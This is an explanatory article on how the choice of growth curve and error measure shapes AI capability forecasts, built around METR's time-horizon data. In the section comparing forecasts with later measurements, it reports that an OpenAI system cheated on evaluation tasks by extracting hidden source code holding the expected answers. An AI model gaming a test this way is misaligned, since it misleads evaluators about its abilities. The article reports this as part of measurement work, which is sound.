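# Choosing the growth curve in AI forecasting models

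## Growth curves and what each one assumes

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are extrapolations. The forecaster chooses a type of equation, called the functional form, fits it to past measurements, and reads off the date at which the curve reaches some level of interest. An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate. A hyperbolic curve grows at a percentage rate that rises with the size of the quantity, so it reaches infinity at a finite date. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential and levels off at a ceiling.

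More than one growth curve often fits the data. Suppose yearly measurements of a quantity are 106, 196, 377, 767 and 1,696. Two simple formulas fit these invented numbers equally well: the exponential 100 × 2^t and the hyperbola 460,000 / (8 − t)^4, where t is the number of years since the first reading.

| Year | Reading | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 106 | 100 | 112 |
| 1 | 196 | 200 | 192 |
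| 2 | 377 | 400 | 355 |
| 3 | 767 | 800 | 736 |
| 4 | 1,696 | 1,600 | 1,797 |
| 5 | | 3,200 | 5,679 |
| 6 | | 6,400 | 28,750 |
| 7 | | 12,800 | 460,000 |
| 8 | | 25,600 | infinite |

Both curves fit every reading to within about 6 per cent, with a typical error of 5 per cent. But the hyperbola passes one million about three years after the last reading, while the exponential takes about nine years.

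### One growth law

Both formulas are solutions of a single equation:

dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here x is the quantity, dx/dt is the speed at which it grows, and a is a positive constant that scales that speed. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, a·x^b, so the exponent b determines how that rate changes as x grows. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the same law, with r = 1 + b, to study AI systems that help build their successors.

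When b is zero, the growth rate is a at every size, and the solution is the exponential x = x₀·e^(a·t), where x₀ is the starting value. The doubling time is always 0.693/a. A population follows this curve if births exceed deaths by the same percentage of the population every year, and a technology follows it if it improves by the same percentage every year.

When b is above zero, the growth rate climbs as x climbs. To solve the equation, collect the x terms on one side, x^−(1+b) dx = a dt, and integrate from the starting value:

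x = (x₀^−b − a·b·t)^(−1/b)

The bracket begins as a positive number and shrinks steadily with time. When it hits zero, x is infinite. That happens at

T = 1 / (a·b·x₀^b)

This date is the finite-time singularity. *Deterministic versus stochastic aspects of superexponential population growth models* (2016) gives the same expression in different notation. Since a·x₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left is 1/(b × the current growth rate). The hyperbola in the table has b = 1/4 and starts at a continuous growth rate of 0.5 a year, so T is 1/(0.25 × 0.5), or 8 years.

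The date of the singularity also depends heavily on b. With a current growth rate of 1 a year, the singularity is 4 years away if b = 0.25, 8 years away if b = 0.125 and 20 years away if b = 0.05. If b = 0, it never happens. A forecaster who is unsure whether b is 0.05 or 0.25 therefore has a 16-year range of possible dates.

Under the hyperbola, each doubling takes 2^−b times as long as the one before, so the quantity can reach infinity in a finite time. With b = 1/4 that factor is 0.84, so the first doubling takes 1.27 years, the next 1.07, and the next 0.90. All the doubling times, though infinite in number, add up to exactly 8 years.

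Output that raises its own growth rate can produce a hyperbolic curve. Ord retells an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the computers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year, and the series of doublings ends after four years. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives an economic version. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. With twice the inputs and twice the technology, output quadruples. Reinvestment in the next generation is therefore four times as large, which raises each of the four from 2 units to 6 and output ninefold, to 36. Output could not accelerate in this way if technology stood still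 or grew at a fixed rate. Roodman's equation for the history of world output adds random shocks to a growth law of the same family.

When b is below zero, growth continues but its percentage rate falls. At b = −1/2 the quantity grows roughly as the square of time, and at b = −1 it grows by the same amount every year. Each doubling takes longer than the last by a fixed proportion, but the quantity eventually passes every level. Research can behave like this when each new idea is harder to find than the last.

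In models of automated AI research, the sign of b depends on two opposing effects. Ord describes a version used by several economists, in which AI systems supply all the research labour and the stock of computing power stays fixed. In this version, b equals λ − β. The parameter λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers (it is one if doubling the researchers doubles progress, and less if they duplicate each other's work), and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Both are difficult to estimate, and b is the difference between them, so a modest error in either can change the forecast from hyperbolic growth to slow power-law growth.

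### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes in the infinity itself. The usual reading is that the model stops applying before T. Roodman likewise suggests that an infinity marks the edge of the range in which a model is accurate, where some factor that was safe to neglect becomes important. He gives the example of the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues, who in 1960 extended a curve through two thousand years of world population and, apparently as a joke, dated infinite population to Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote. The curve fitted two millennia of data well but did not predict this change, which was less than a decade away.

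Hyperbolic growth is only one kind of superexponential growth, which is any growth whose doubling time shrinks. Some superexponential curves never reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. If the pattern continues, the doubling time keeps falling, but by smaller and smaller proportions, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Under the law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), by contrast, any b above zero produces a singularity. The singularity follows from writing growth as a power of x, and measurements over a limited range cannot confirm it.

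Ord adds a physical reason for caution. A laboratory has to design, train and test one AI system before that system can help with the next. If each round of this feedback has a minimum length, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so the quantity stays finite no matter how much each round adds. If each round multiplies capability by the same factor, growth speeds up as the rounds get shorter, then settles into a faster exponential once they reach the minimum. Ord regards superexponential growth without a singularity as the default outcome, in which case a hyperbola would describe one phase of the growth at best.

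### Growth with a ceiling

The logistic law adds a brake to the exponential:

dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K)

The logistic curve follows dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when x is far below it. The proportional growth rate at any point is k·(1 − x/K), so it is 99 per cent of k when x is 1 per cent of K, 90 per cent at a tenth of K, and 50 per cent at half of K. While x is a small fraction of K, growth is almost exactly exponential, dx/dt = k·x. Yearly gains rise until x reaches K/2, the inflection point, and then fall.

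Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and would double every year if nothing held it back. After four years, a pure exponential gives 1,600, a logistic curve with a ceiling of one million gives 1,598, and one with a ceiling of 100,000 gives 1,576. Measurements with 5 per cent error cannot distinguish the three curves, though the two ceilings differ by a factor of ten. The curve with the lower ceiling does not reach its inflection point until around year 10.

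Growth follows a logistic curve when it uses up something limited. In the standard population model, the limit is the number of animals a territory can feed. *Application of Differential Equations in Projecting Growth Trajectories* (2017) covers both logistic and hyperbolic growth with one formula, in which the relative growth rate is a constant plus a multiple of the quantity's size. A negative multiple gives a logistic curve, and a positive one gives a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in finite time. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* describes another way logistic growth can become hyperbolic. If people invent ways to feed more people, and the limit therefore rises faster than in proportion to the population, it stops slowing growth and a singularity appears. A forecaster who uses a logistic curve is therefore assuming both that a limit exists and that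 progress does not raise it much.

Equal distances represent equal differences on a linear scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic scale. The table compares how the curves look on each.

| Curve | Doubling time | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (b = 0) | Constant | Low for a long time, then steep | Straight line |
| Hyperbolic (b above 0) | Shrinks by a fixed proportion each time | Low for a long time, then almost vertical | Bends upward and becomes vertical at T |
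| Power-law (b below 0) | Lengthens by a fixed proportion each time | Gentle curve; a straight line at b = −1 | Bends downward but keeps rising |
| Logistic | Nearly constant at first, then longer; no doubling starts above K/2 | S-shape | Straight line that bends over and goes flat at K |

An exponential and a hyperbola are easy to confuse on a linear scale, since both resemble a hockey stick. On a logarithmic scale the exponential is a straight line and the hyperbola bends upward, though the bend shows only if the series is long enough. Roodman plotted world output since 10,000 BCE with time on a logarithmic scale too, measured as years remaining until 2047, the singularity date in his fitted model. The historical estimates lie close to a straight line on those axes, as they would if growth were hyperbolic.

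### The quantity on the vertical axis: the 50% time horizon

Much of the recent argument about growth curves concerns the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure at METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of advanced AI systems. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. For example, one METR task is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from examples. It takes a skilled person 56 minutes. A system with a 56-minute time horizon should succeed on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length.

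A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system runs. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A 50% success rate at a given task length also doesn't mean the system has a 50% chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

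To find the horizon, METR times people on each task, has the AI system attempt it several times, and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the length of the task:

p = σ(β·(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is now the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A system with that β and a horizon of 56 minutes would have an 80% chance of success on an 11-minute task and a 20% chance on one that takes 4 hours 40 minutes.

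The function σ is a logistic curve, which often causes confusion, but METR's use of it does not imply a plateau in AI progress. The curve relates one system's probability of success to task length at a single point in time, and its ceiling is known in advance because no probability exceeds 100 per cent. A logistic trend would plot the time horizons of successive systems against calendar dates, and the forecaster would have to estimate its ceiling from the data. METR instead fits an exponential trend to the horizons it derives from the success curves, with a doubling time of about seven months in the original paper.

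The two steps are still connected, because the trend is fitted to points that come from the success curve. METR (2026) replaced the logistic success curve with other reasonable shapes and found that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the strongest system on the measure, varied by a factor of about 1.5. Sampling error is larger. A separate note on the measure's limitations (METR, 2026) puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent systems. In the invented series above, the exponential and the hyperbola differ by a factor of 1.8 in year 5, so a single measurement with that much error would not decide between them. Comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise, because a task set that happens to be easy raises every system's score.

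Time horizon may also be an uneven unit of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the systems hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a system improved at a steady pace, its horizon would double faster while it crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, and a forecaster could mistake this for a change in the growth law.

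## The exponential fit to AI time horizons

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the time horizons against release dates. This fit is the only part of METR's method that assumes exponential growth.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues put together 170 tasks. Of these, 66 take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 come from HCAST, METR's collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks, and take from one minute to about thirty hours. The other seven are eight-hour research problems from RE-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. The researchers estimated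 the lengths of 21 tasks that had no usable times.

Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits the success curve by logistic regression, which picks the horizon and steepness that make the observed results most probable. Some tasks are near-copies of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so a task from a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. METR fits each system separately, so adding a new system does not change the horizons of earlier ones.

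The trend line is

log₂ h = c + m·(release date)

where h is the horizon of a system that was among the most capable at its release. Ordinary least squares picks the c and m that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, m is the number of doublings per day, and 1/m is the doubling time in days. Distances in logarithms treat a horizon that is twice too long and one that is half as long as it should be as equal errors, which distances in minutes would not.

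In 2025 Kwa and colleagues fitted this line to 12 systems. The earliest, OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and the latest, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon therefore grew 3,300-fold, or nearly 12 doublings, in just over six years. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, about seven months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. To get the interval, they randomly resampled the task families, tasks and attempts 10,000 times and recalculated the doubling time for each sample. An easy draw of tasks raises the whole line but barely changes its slope, so they trust the slope more than any single horizon.

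The slope also matters more to a forecast than the current horizon does. In their worked example, OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes, so a horizon of one working month (167 hours) is eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

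### How the starting year changes the trend

The seven-month doubling time is now mainly of historical interest. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 systems on a larger suite of 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the old suite. The doubling time depended heavily on where the series started.

| Systems from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
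|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

The 197-day figure uses the old horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test on the new tasks. METR also said the long series looked slightly less straight than before.

In March 2026 METR removed a term left in its regression by mistake, which had penalised steep success curves. The correction shortened the horizons of recent systems by up to 20 per cent but changed the trend very little. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page based on METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. Poleg's *Old/New* gives the same doubling time since 2023 and about 188 days for the whole series.

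Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent while that of GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, which steepened the line between them. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. People have completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR credits Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, with pointing out that a consistent error in those estimates would distort the measured acceleration in 2025.

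Before publishing, Kwa and colleagues found that their estimate of the growth rate depended on the starting year. In their first series, which began in 2023, time horizons doubled about every six months, but among the 2024 systems alone they doubled about every three. They judged that no extrapolation from so short a series would be robust, so they wrote the 66 very short tasks to measure systems back to 2019. The longer series narrowed the error bars, but fitting a single exponential to it meant assuming that the growth rate had stayed constant for six years. OpenAI's o3 was already further above the fitted line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

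A forecaster who begins the fit in 2024 is in effect using two exponentials that meet at a bend. Fox reads the data this way in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, with a doubling time of about seven months before the bend and about three and a half after. He links the change to reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Growth may instead have sped up gradually all along.

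A straight line fitted to the logarithms of a series can have a high R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, even when the doubling time is not constant. Two invented series illustrate this, each with eight yearly readings and no measurement error. In the first, the quantity doubles every 7 months for five years and every 3.5 months for the last two. In the second, the doubling time shrinks smoothly from about 12 months to 3.6. The line has an R² of 0.97 for the first series and 0.98 for the second. In both, the fitted doubling time gets shorter the later the fit starts.

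| Readings in the fit | Series with a bend | Smooth acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.7 months | 5.5 months |
| Last four | 4.1 months | 4.3 months |
| Last three | 3.5 months | 4.0 months |

METR's doubling times of 197, 131 and 89 days show the same pattern, so either the bent series or the smooth one could have produced them. The forecasts diverge later, and two years after the last measurement the bent series still doubles every 3.5 months, while the smooth one doubles every 3.0 months.

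Recent measurements do not show whether the speed-up has continued. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) to 60 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and 320 for its Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The doubling time was about 80 days over the first nine months and about 113 over the next nine. This apparent slowdown could be measurement error, because the confidence interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 40 minutes, the horizon doubled exactly three times in each period and growth was steady.

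*METR Time Horizons*, an essay that followed the January update, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Kwa and colleagues considered a similar explanation. Developers had begun to train systems specifically to carry out long sequences of actions, and the gains could be a one-time boost. On balance they thought such training more likely to raise the growth rate. If it was a one-time boost, an exponential fitted from 2024 onward would project a temporary speed-up into the future.

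### The date of a one-month horizon

Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, as their target because a system that can do a month of a person's work might write large applications or make scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long new employees take to learn enough about a company to be useful. The number of doublings needed to reach the target is the base-2 logarithm of the target divided by the current horizon, and multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time needed. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of about 4.9 hours after METR's correction, so it is 5.1 doublings short of the target.

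| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original paper | 207 days | 3.4-fold | October 2028 |
| Since 2019, re-estimate | 197 days | 3.6-fold | August 2028 |
| Since 2023, re-estimate | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024, re-estimate | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

All four rows use an exponential, yet their dates span 20 months. Sampling error widens the range further, since the interval for the trend since 2023 runs from May 2027 to February 2028. The starting point matters less. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, the three re-estimated trends reach a one-month horizon in February 2028, June 2027 and January 2027.

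Kwa and colleagues gave a later central estimate, mid-2029, because they extended the fitted line itself. In November 2025 that line was at about two hours, well below Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon. A forecaster who believes in a single exponential should start from the line and attribute results above it to chance, while one who believes the trend has bent has reason to start from the newest systems.

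In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested how far noise could move the forecast date. They resampled the tasks, attempts and AI systems, varied the regression's weights and settings, and multiplied each task's length by a random error as large as those in the human timings. With 10,000 perturbations of each kind, the 80 per cent interval ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. An earlier version of the paper gave a range from late 2028 to early 2031.

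This interval covers error in the position and slope of the trend line, which the analysis assumes is straight. It excludes any later change in the trend and any difference between test tasks and real work, and Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to those two factors. They also fitted the 2024–25 systems alone, which put half the probability in late 2026 and 2027. This moved the date by about two years, as much as the width of the interval, but they had little confidence in the fit because it used only seven systems.

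### Why Kwa and colleagues rejected other curves

In an appendix (H.1 in the current version, numbered differently in the earlier one), Kwa and colleagues report that the exponential has an R² of at least 0.96 and that linear and hyperbolic curves fit poorly. A rough check, drawing each curve through the horizons of GPT-2 and o3, shows why. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a measured horizon of about 5 minutes. For that date, the exponential gives 7 minutes, the straight line gives 73 minutes, and the simplest hyperbola, a constant divided by the time left until the singularity, gives 6 seconds. The hyperbola also has to put the singularity less than a day after o3's release, because it can grow 3,300-fold between the two models only if the time left shrinks 3,300-fold.

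The simple hyperbola's poor fit rules out a strongly curved hyperbola but not a mildly curved one. In the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), the simple hyperbola has b = 1, and the exponential is the limit as b falls to zero. If b is also fitted, the best hyperbola is at least as close to the data as the best exponential. The question is then whether the data support a small positive b.

The appendix handles more flexible curves with a different argument. In a double exponential, the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially:

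log h = a + b·e^(c·(t + d))

Here a, b, c and d are constants to fit, and t is the release date. When c is small, the curve is almost a straight line, so this form includes the ordinary exponential and can always match the data at least as well. Kwa and colleagues left it out because the extra parameters would probably fit noise in 12 points that already lie close to a line.

METR set aside the logistic curve because the data show no sign of levelling off, which makes it essentially impossible to predict whether or when a plateau will come. On the web page where it tracks its measurements, METR calls the logistic a "poor fit". This is misleading, since a logistic with a distant ceiling matches the data as well as the exponential does. METR also notes there that small differences in the data can lead to very different ceilings.

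Kwa and colleagues also cite Roodman's stochastic model of economic growth, which can run to infinity, and note that such models often have large uncertainties. They accept that wide uncertainty may be right for a long-range forecast, but they describe possible changes in the trend in words instead of modeling them. Their exponential is therefore a baseline, and they expected future growth to depart from it.

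### The case for the exponential as the default

The exponential has two parameters, and one of them, the doubling time, is easy to compare across data sets. It can also be fitted to crude measurements. The tasks range in length over a factor of about 10,000, so the slope is almost the same whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

Exponential growth also appears in other data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, with doubling times of two to six months. Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for the 2024 systems on the tasks in their own study. They suspect that the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long the easiest repairs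 take, which would shorten the horizons of weak systems and steepen the line. Exponential growth therefore has broader support than any particular doubling time.

Growth in training compute is another argument for the exponential fit. The compute used to train leading language models doubled every six to ten months and grew at least 10,000-fold after GPT-2, or about 13 doublings. If the horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute, and compute grows at a steady percentage rate, then the horizon grows exponentially too. The fixed power is an assumption, but it is compatible with the horizon's nearly 12 doublings over a similar period.

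The same argument implies that the exponential lasts only as long as its inputs grow steadily. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the supply of computing power can grow by many more factors of ten within five years. They expect this limit to slow the trend somewhat, with better algorithms making up part of the loss. They also think AI systems will probably automate a substantial part of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would speed up the trend before horizons reach one month.

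### Forecasts against later measurements

The long-run trend predicted horizons reasonably well through most of 2025 and then underestimated them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, so a seven-month doubling time implies a frontier horizon of about two and a half hours that November. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that month, at 2 hours 42 minutes and called the result on-trend. Claude Opus 4.5 came out days later and measured 4 hours 49 minutes, almost twice the forecast. By Kwa's count, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, while a seven-month doubling time would have produced only 2.4-fold growth.

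Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, described a similar miss in early 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month of making her own software engineering forecasts, she found them much too conservative.

The next table extends each of METR's three January trends from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4.9 hours and compares the projections with later measurements. The measured values for the two Claude systems come from Metavert's reading of METR's file. METR reported the values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system, in June 2026.

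| System | 197-day trend | 131-day trend | 89-day trend | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 6.3 h | 7.2 h | 8.7 h | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 7.9 h | 10 h | 14 h | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 10 h | 15 h | 26 h | 11.3 h (5–40), or above 270 h |

The fastest of the three trends gives the closest forecasts for both Claude systems, but they are still too low. This favours a bend or an acceleration over a single exponential since 2019, though not decisively. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 include all three forecasts, and the slowest trend's forecast is just below the interval for Claude Mythos Preview.

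The Claude results are also subject to a selection effect, because both systems set records and the highest of several noisy measurements is more likely to be too high than too low. GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026, had a measured time horizon of only 5.7 hours. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost exactly on the 131-day trend. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the difference shows how much a few tasks can sway a result.

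The result for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot help choose between the trends. The system cheated on some tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated the system's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The three trends, extended from Claude Opus 4.5, reach about 15, 26 and 59 hours by early October 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it would need longer tasks to tell which trend is closest.

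## How the scale and the error measure change which curve fits best

Least squares picks the curve with the smallest total of squared misses, so the result depends on the units of the misses.

Time horizons span such a wide range that the choice of scale strongly affects which curve fits best. Suppose a curve is 20 per cent too low for both GPT-2 (2 seconds) and o3 (110 minutes). In minutes, it misses GPT-2 by 0.007 and o3 by 22. The o3 miss is 3,300 times larger, and after squaring it counts almost 11 million times as much. Minimising squared error in minutes therefore favours a curve that is slightly closer to the newest systems, almost regardless of its errors on the old ones. In base-2 logarithms, both misses are 0.32 doublings and count equally.

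### A worked example with three readings

Suppose, as an invented example, that a horizon is 1, 10 and 150 minutes in three successive years.

An exponential fitted in logarithms is a straight line through the base-2 logarithms of the readings, which are 0, 3.32 and 7.23. Because the three readings are evenly spaced in time, the best line rises each year by half the difference between the last and the first, which is 3.61, and passes through the average of all three, 3.52, in the middle year. Converted back to minutes, the line gives 0.93, 11.4 and 140.

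When errors are measured in minutes, the best fit for the simplest hyperbola is 8.8/(2.0587 − t), which gives 4.3, 8.3 and 150 minutes and reaches infinity three weeks after the last reading. Its squared errors add up to 3.3² + 1.7² + 0², or about 14, while the exponential's add up to 0.07² + 1.4² + 9.8², or about 98. The hyperbola appears to fit seven times better.

This comparison is unfair, because the exponential minimised a different error from the one that scores it. The table adds the two missing fits.

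| Curve | Fitted in | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | | 1 | 10 | 150 | | |
| Exponential | logarithms | 0.93 | 11.4 | 140 | 98 | 0.06 |
| Hyperbola | minutes | 4.3 | 8.3 | 150 | 14 | 4.5 |
| Exponential | minutes | 0.67 | 10.0 | 150 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | 2.3 | 4.4 | 150 | 32 | 2.7 |

When both curves use the same error measure, the exponential fits much better. Its error is 0.1 against 14 in minutes, and 0.06 against 2.7 in doublings. The error measure also changes the exponential's forecast. For year 3, fitting in logarithms gives about 1,700 minutes and fitting in minutes gives about 2,200.

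### The 2025 dispute over a hyperbola

A mixed comparison of this kind led to a false result in 2025, shortly after METR added GPT-5 to its data. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum, suggested that time horizons might behave like physical quantities near a phase transition, which grow as a power of the remaining distance to a critical point. He fitted the curve

H = C / (T − t)^q

where H is the horizon, T is the date of the singularity, and C and q are positive constants. This is the hyperbola of the growth law dx/dt = a·x^(1+b), with b = 1/q. With q = 1 its squared error was a third of the exponential's, and larger values of q did better still. The singularity came very soon: November 2025 for q = 1, May 2026 for q = 2 and November 2026 for q = 3.

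Another contributor read the code and found that it fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then scored both curves on the horizons themselves, in squared hours. The hyperbola with q = 2 had a total error of 0.2088 and the exponential 1.2915. He refitted the exponential to the horizons themselves, which cut its error to 0.1067, about half the hyperbola's. Refitting the hyperbola to the logarithms raised its error to about 6.9.

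The 6.9 is weaker evidence than the 0.1067. The critic compared it directly with the other totals, so it is apparently also in squared hours, a measure that gives a log-fitted hyperbola a large error for any miss near its singularity. The 6.9 therefore doesn't show how well the hyperbola fits when the error is also measured in logs. The large miss on GPT-4 in the previous section is evidence on that question, but only for q = 1.

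The first contributor accepted the criticism and added a note at the top of his post saying it contained a big error. He still thought his theoretical reasons for expecting a hyperbola were sound, but said they had no experimental confirmation so far. He also noted that he had ignored METR's confidence intervals.

The early singularity dates came mostly from his expectations, and his own results had already pointed away from them. The error kept falling until q reached 40, which corresponds to b = 0.025, and a hyperbola with such a small b is nearly an exponential. He stopped at q = 3 because exponents in physics are usually close to one and he expected the singularity to come within a few months of a one-month horizon.

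Later measurements fit one of his curves, q = 3, better than the critic's refitted exponential. The singularity dates for q = 1 and q = 2 have passed, and horizons are still finite. For Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the q = 3 curve implied horizons of about 5, 10 and 21 hours, and the exponential implied about 4, 6 and 8. METR measured 4.9, 12.0 and 17.4. This is weak support for q = 3, since METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, the confidence intervals are wide, and q = 3 was one of several values presented. The same curve implies a horizon of about 3,800 hours, nearly two years of work, by early October 2026, and an infinite horizon on 15 November.

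The critic's refit also shows how much the error measure can change a doubling time. His exponential, fit in hours, doubles every four and a half months, compared with about seven in METR's fit to logarithms. It gives GPT-2 a horizon of a twentieth of a second, which is nearly 40 times too short but adds almost nothing to the squared error in hours. Early systems have so little effect on a fit in hours that it is much like a fit that begins in 2023 or 2024.

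### Choosing between the two error measures

Least squares works best when every measurement has errors of about the same size. METR's errors are closer to proportional, roughly a factor of two in each direction. An error of half an hour either way would make sense for o3, but for GPT-2 it would include negative horizons. Logarithms turn proportional errors into errors of about equal size, so they are the better choice for time horizons, and METR uses them.

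One drawback of a log scale is that it gives a two-second horizon from 2019 as much influence as a twelve-hour horizon from 2026, although the error bars on recent systems are wider even in proportional terms. If the growth rate has changed, the old systems also pull the fitted line away from the current trend. The critic added that several curves looked like about equally good fits to the data. A double exponential had nearly the same error as the exponential but implied much faster growth later. An S-shaped curve had a lower error, partly because it has more parameters, and implied much slower growth.

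### From human time to difficulty

A fit to logarithms treats each doubling of the horizon as an equal step. It is not always an equal step in difficulty for AI systems, because of the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen found that stretch by replacing the straight line in METR's success curve, which ties difficulty to the logarithm of human time, with a curve f:

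log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the AI system's ability, and β is a steepness common to all systems. The function f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces that never decreases. It converts human time to difficulty in the same way for all 26 systems.

A fuller version is an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty together. A task's difficulty is f of its human time, plus a random amount for its family of similar tasks and another for the task itself. The model also allows for similarity between repeated attempts at the same task. If attempts were independent, a system would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60 per cent of tasks. This happened on 83 per cent, so ten attempts at one task carry much less information than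 one attempt at each of ten tasks.

To test the models, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group after fitting on the other four. They scored the predictions with 12 metrics, which combined four scoring rules with three ways of weighting the tasks. The baseline was a version of METR's model with one steepness for all systems, which had beaten METR's standard model on 11 of the 12 metrics. Both new models had better average scores than this baseline on all 12. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, some of whose new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals. These systems are the most affected by the flat stretch, which METR's straight line cannot fit. For the strongest systems, the models give nearly the same estimates.

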